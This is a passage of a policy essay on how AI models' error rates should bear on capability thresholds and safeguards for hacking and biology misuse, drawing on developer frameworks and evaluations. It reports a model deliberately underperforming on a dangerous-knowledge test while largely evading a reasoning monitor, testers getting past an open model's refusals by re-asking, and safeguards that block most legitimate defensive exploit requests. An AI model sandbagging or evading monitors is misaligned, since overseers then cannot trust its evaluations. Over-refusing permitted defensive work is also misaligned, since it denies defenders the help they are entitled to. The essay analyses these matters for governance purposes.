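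The researchers had also made the reasonable prediction that errors on easy diagrams would reduce people's trust more than errors on hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance, so the prediction had little support.

Attackers may behave differently from people bidding a few cents on diagrams. They might check everything if they risk prison, or nothing if they are sending a million emails. The experiment also measured how willing people were to use a tool, not how carefully they checked its work, and it showed participants every error, whereas an attacker has to find them. A misuse study should record how often participants check outputs and whether they check more after catching a mistake, because people who trust a tool too much act on false results, while those who trust it too little ignore good results or waste time confirming them.

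### Which measure fits which attacker

Before choosing a test, evaluators should describe the attacker they have in mind. Zhang proposes six attributes for this: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Money and time help determine how many attempts an attacker can make, and prior knowledge helps determine which errors they will catch.

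| Attacker | Most useful measure of success | What to record about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Has one attempt | pass@1 on an unfamiliar target | Errors that alert the defender or cannot be undone |
| Can make many attempts | pass@k within the attacker's budget, and cost per confirmed success | False success reports and the cost of each check |
| Novice | Share of novices who succeed when they judge their own work | Errors they miss, including critical failures in their final plans |
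| Expert | Time to a confirmed success, compared with working without the model | Minutes spent checking, and failures left after correction |

If the test resembles the real target, an average across repeated runs, such as Anthropic's 98% for Firefox, is a reasonable starting point for estimating how likely an attacker with one attempt is to succeed. For an attacker who can make many attempts, evaluators should also publish the results for each target, so that readers can see whether retries would help. In both cases, they should report results from before and after practice on a copy of the target.

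Counts of critical failures are most informative for novices, who will leave many of the failures uncorrected. For experts, the number of failures that remain after correction and the time spent correcting them matter more.

Evaluators will need to combine these measures for most real attackers. For example, a well-funded group with one trained biologist and a deadline can pay for many attempts but has only one person who can interpret the results. To estimate what a model adds for that group, an evaluator would limit *k* to the number of results the biologist could check in time, even if the group could afford more attempts.

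## Whether falling error rates should trigger stricter safeguards

Developers have relied on their models' weaknesses before. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, attributes the safety of earlier releases to "our models' own limitations". Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI decided that one of its models no longer had those limitations in hacking. Policies like this one define when a model needs stronger safeguards, but they rarely mention error rates.

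### Reliability in the current thresholds

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. In biology, a model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

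The words "without human intervention" make these partly tests of reliability. A model that needs somebody to catch its mistakes does not meet the condition, and the word "many" rules out a single lucky success. But OpenAI sets no success rate. A model that can break into each of 20 hardened systems once in 50 attempts might count as Critical if a program can pick out the successes, but might not if a person has to.

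The framework also covers harm that a model causes by itself, without a malicious user. For such harm, OpenAI accepts a model's inability to carry out tasks autonomously as a possible argument that the model is safe. It does not list that argument among the protections against malicious users, which are refusals, monitoring and restricted access.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the thresholds of the industry group's large developers. One of Meta's thresholds refers to "reliable exploitation" of critical unknown flaws before defenders can find and fix them, but gives no rate. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model's help with major attacks would add to expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends partly on an attack's chance of success, so model errors should lower it, but the threshold doesn't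 specify by how much.

The Frontier Model Forum finds broad agreement on two dangers: models that help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out entire attacks without human involvement. Help counts if it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time an attack requires. A model that makes fewer errors could do this even without new knowledge. But the thresholds mostly concern unskilled attackers, and skilled attackers can benefit from a model that is still too unreliable for novices.

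Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for hacking. In biology and chemistry, its lower threshold concerns significant help to people with basic technical training. A model crosses the higher threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist for the whole job, including "verification and validation". This is the clearest mention of checking in any of these policies. A model has not crossed the higher threshold if only such a specialist can check its work, and Anthropic reasoned this way about Mythos 5.1.

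The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets no error rate that would trigger stricter safeguards. It leaves developers to define their own risk tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for cyber offense, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control.

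### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began tightening safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical, before it was sure that the model had reached that level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level after several days of internal tests. The company restricted the model's network and tool access further, strengthened the protection of its weights, and monitored everything the model did as an agent. It also paused internal work that did not yet meet the new rules.

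OpenAI was also dealing with a separate accident at the time, in which agents taking one of its hacking tests had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. GPT-6 Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that the largest planned training run was still on hold. The company restarted a large run on August 28. The evidence about GPT-6 Astra therefore explains only part of the delay.

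OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. Benchmark scores contributed, but the most direct evidence came from two long tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In one, experts gave the model a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and some standard tools. They could supervise it for safety and validate its results, but not suggest ideas. The model, which could run up to 64 helper agents, took 29 hours to produce a working attack. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked it to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In the other test, the model took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

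The first browser result was a partly false success, and it took an expert to notice. An attacker could also have found the mistake by running the exploit against the official release on a private machine, which would have taken some computing time but no expert. OpenAI gives times for these tests but no success rate. So in practice, "without human intervention" meant that the model had succeeded at least once on each target, with people checking the results.

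OpenAI released the model on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. Its framework had called for halting further development of a Critical model until the company specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of the new rules and continued with smaller training runs.

The released model has several layers of protection besides its own refusals. Classifiers monitor its internal activity and can pause a reply while a second check determines whether the content is harmful. Another monitor reviews the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. If an account looks risky, the model refuses a wider range of requests. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers, and planned to add vetted defenders later through a program called Daybreak Blue.

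OpenAI expected these safeguards to cause legitimate users "more friction than we ultimately intend". They could interrupt defensive security work, long-running tasks and even work unrelated to security. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with standard access, compared with 92% through Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on an organization's own defenses, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Many defenders use a proof of concept to find out whether a reported flaw is real, so the safeguards make checking harder for defenders who lack special access.

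OpenAI rated the same model, GPT-6 Astra, High in biology. OpenAI's four tests for the Critical level measure how well a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, and GPT-6 Astra fell short of the provisional threshold on all four. On one, it scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60, no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that predicts experiments accurately lets its user skip some of the trial and error, so these tests come closer than most to measuring how much checking a model saves.

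### Four possible triggers

A developer or regulator who wanted a clearer rule could require stricter safeguards when one of the following happens:

- the model's success rate reaches a fixed level
- the cost per confirmed success falls to a fixed fraction of the cost without the model
- the human checking needed per confirmed success falls below a fixed amount
- the model succeeds at all within a generous number of attempts, so that it gets no credit for unreliability

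The two invented models from the previous section show how much the choice matters. Both succeed in 40% of attempts, but Model B reports far more of its failures as successes. The levels in this table are also invented, and the costs are based on $30 per hour of a person's time and $2 per attempt.

| Trigger | Model A | Model B | Either model with an automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of at least 50% | No (40%) | No (40%) | No (40%) |
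| Half the cost of working without the model | Yes ($52, not $120) | No ($84, not $120) | Yes (about $18, not $91) |
| Less than 90 minutes of human checking per success | Yes (69 minutes) | No (132 minutes) | Yes (1 or 2 minutes) |
| At least one success likely in ten attempts | Yes (99%) | Yes (99%) | Yes (99%) |

A fixed success rate is the easiest rule to explain, but whether a model reaches it depends heavily on the test. GPT-6 Astra would have met a 50% trigger on Irregular's multi-stage attacks, where it averaged 59%, but not on the firm's challenges with real software and hardware, of which it solved 38%. A developer could stay under the limit by choosing harder tasks or allowing less computing power. Chance also affects the result. If the trigger were 8 successes in 10 runs, a model with a true success rate of 70% would meet it about 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90%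 would fail to meet it about 7% of the time.

A model might also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The model was following instructions, but triggering stricter safeguards when success rates rise would give a misaligned model a reason to underperform without being told to.

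For hacking, a trigger based on success rate is likely to tighten safeguards too late, because an attacker who can check outputs easily and in private can use a model that works one time in ten. For biology, evaluators can measure success only on written tests and harmless laboratory tasks, and a high score on a written test is weak evidence that anyone could carry out the work.

The cost trigger accounts for retries and checks as well as errors, and developers already reason in similar terms. In a November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind said its work on cyber risk focused on how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra covers expertise, time, cost and effort. Anthropic uses a cost figure for a different danger, automated AI research, where one way for a model to cross the threshold is to replace all the company's researchers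 and research engineers at no more than five times their cost.

Such a trigger could fire because computing got cheaper or checking got easier, even if the model made as many mistakes as before. That is an advantage, because attackers benefit from the same changes. But most tests take place when a developer releases a model, and somebody may publish a better automatic check months later. OpenAI says it watches for new ways of getting more out of its models and reassesses its tests as needed, which leaves the timing to the company.

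A developer could avoid the cost trigger by comparing each new model only with last year's. A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices make known weapons compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. Cost figures can also omit human work. Irregular estimated that the computing cost per solved challenge was about a third as high with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, but this estimate doesn't include the cost of checking outputs.

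Evaluators can add up most of these costs for hacking on a simulated network. For biology, they would have to estimate the price of experiments they cannot safely run, and they could not put a price on the attacker's final check, whether the weapon works on people. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

A limit on human checking resembles OpenAI's Critical threshold, where the permitted amount is roughly zero. Evaluators would have to specify whose time counts, because an hour of a leading virologist's time is a much greater obstacle than an hour of a novice's. They would also have to count minutes per confirmed success. Otherwise, participants who accepted every answer would make the model look dangerously reliable. A developer could also make the model look safer by testing it with slow checkers or withholding an automatic check that attackers have.

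This trigger would fire very early for exploit writing, because a program can do nearly all the checking even when the model is weak. In biology it might fire too late. A model could save an expert months of planning and still leave weeks of laboratory checks, so the checking time would stay above any low limit.

The no-credit rule is the most cautious. Evaluators assume that an attacker can recognize every success without effort or expense, and they test only whether the model can succeed. OpenAI's approach is already close to this, since it treats any test result as a minimum and, in biology, also reports scores that count refused answers as correct. But the rule needs a cap on attempts, because someone guessing at a four-option question will almost certainly hit the right answer within 20 tries without showing any ability. The cap should reflect how many attempts an attacker has the resources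 to make, and a developer could evade the rule by setting the cap too low.

The rule's assumption is nearly correct for exploits that an attacker can test privately. It exaggerates the danger in a monitored network, where failures set off alarms, and exaggerates it most in biology, where much of the difficulty is recognizing a right answer. Nearly every new model would trigger the rule in biology.

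No single trigger suits both cybersecurity and biology. The no-credit rule is probably best for exploit writing, because attackers can check exploits with little effort. For intrusions into live networks and for biology, the cost per confirmed success is a better measure of the danger, provided that evaluators publish a range and developers act on its lower end.

### Whether to act before errors fall

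Any trigger based on measured results may leave too little time to respond. OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra's safeguards in 27 days, but it was extending protections it had strengthened with each launch since February, when it first released a model it treated as High for hacking. A developer with no existing safeguards would probably need much longer.

Success rates can jump between one release and the next. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A trigger set at 50% would have given no warning. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose from about 0.37 to 3.2, or 8.6 times. A jump of the same size would take a model from about 10% to 50%, so a developer who needed three months to prepare for a 50% success rate would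 have to start at about 10%.

That calculation uses two models and one test, and some jumps are larger. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to always succeeding, so a trigger based on full successes would have given no warning.

Companies have responded by leaving a margin. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level for hacking, and its framework calls for work on safeguards to begin once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds. It may also adjust a threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges the model is still far from the critical level. This avoids false alarms, but it lets Google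 change the threshold after seeing the result.

It is hard to know how large a margin to leave. According to Anthropic's public history of its policy (2026), the company gave up in 2024 on confidently predicting how much further a model could scale before becoming dangerous. In February 2026, it reported that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its AI research thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required subjective judgments. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published the kind of risk report that crossing it would have required.

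The main argument against acting early is that restrictions also affect people who use the models for good. OpenAI's internal monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers. Defenders may also gain more from reliability than attackers do. Suppose a model reports 100 flaws in a program, of which 10 are real, and each report takes an hour to check. A maintainer who checks them all spends 100 hours, while an attacker who stops at the first real flaw spends about 9 on average. If a better model reports the same 10 real flaws but only 10 false ones, the maintainer saves 80 hours and the attacker about 7, so restricting that model would add more to the maintainer's work than to the attacker's.

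But the hours are worth more to the attacker, who needs only one unfixed flaw, than to the maintainer, who still has to fix all ten. Whether reliability helps defenders overall depends on whether they get the model before attackers do and how quickly they can fix the flaws it finds.

Developers could resolve much of this disagreement by separating preparation from restriction. Building classifiers, testing them and verifying defenders' identities doesn't stop anyone from using a model. A low trigger could start that work, and a higher one could impose the restrictions. Early preparation still costs money, and some of it would prove unnecessary, but a developer can shelve unused safeguards more easily than it can build them in a hurry.

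If a model becomes more reliable, that should be enough to start the process, even if it has gained no new knowledge. Google's framework allows for this, since a material increase in performance can lead to a new assessment if it undermines the reasons for considering the model safe. If an evaluator judged a model safe because it failed too often, a large drop in its failure rate undermines that reason.

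### Open-weight models

All of this assumes that a developer can add safeguards later, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The gap was wider on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, then stalled. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports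 that the best closed models came close to finishing.

Open models were also cheaper, at the developers' advertised prices.

| | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Full-length network attack run: Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 | $46 |
| Full-length network attack run: Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 | $1.19 |
| Per task that both always solved: Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Per task that both always solved: Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

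The $1.19 run is cheap partly because it uses a weaker model. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model even when it was new. Whether the low price makes up for this depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a closed model succeeds in half of its $85 runs. If checks are free, each success costs $170, and a model at $1.19 a run costs less per success if it succeeds more than 0.7% of the time. If every run needs a $50 check, the cheap model has to succeed about 19% of the time to match the closed model's cost per success. Cheap, unreliable models are therefore most useful to attackers who can check results automatically.

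Safeguards barely slowed AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again. AISI did not tune the models for the tests, so its results probably slightly understate what open models can do.

If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, open models would match it between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large gains that closed models have made since April 2026. The estimate also covers only hacking, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

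A threshold on one closed model therefore mostly delays attackers, and it may make no difference to some of them. Most of the ARTEX servers that investigators analyzed used inexpensive Chinese models, which restrictions on GPT-6 Astra do not affect. The delay matters more when an attack, such as one on a hardened browser, needs the best available model. Defenders with access to that model could use the four to seven months before attackers get an equivalent to find and fix many flaws. This only works if enough defenders have access, which is another reason safeguards should not keep them out for long.

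The release of a powerful open model could also weaken the safeguards on closed ones. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google also considers other public models, reasoning that its own release adds little risk if similar models with few protections are already available.

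A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has the strongest reason not to let the model's unreliability lower its estimate of the risk, at least for hacking. It has to consider what attackers could do with the model for years, including with better checks and supporting software that nobody has built yet. OpenAI's framework treats releasing weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and suggests that testers first train the model further, as an attacker might. Google's framework allows the company to release weights even for a model at a critical level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

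The benefits of open models are substantial. AISI points out that organizations can run them without sending data to anyone else, adapt them to their own work and rely on them not to change. A hospital or bank might want all three from a model that searches its software for flaws. A developer could preserve much of this value by keeping a model closed for several months while defenders use it, then publishing the weights. Waiting would help less in biology, where defenses such as vaccines take much longer to prepare than a software fix.
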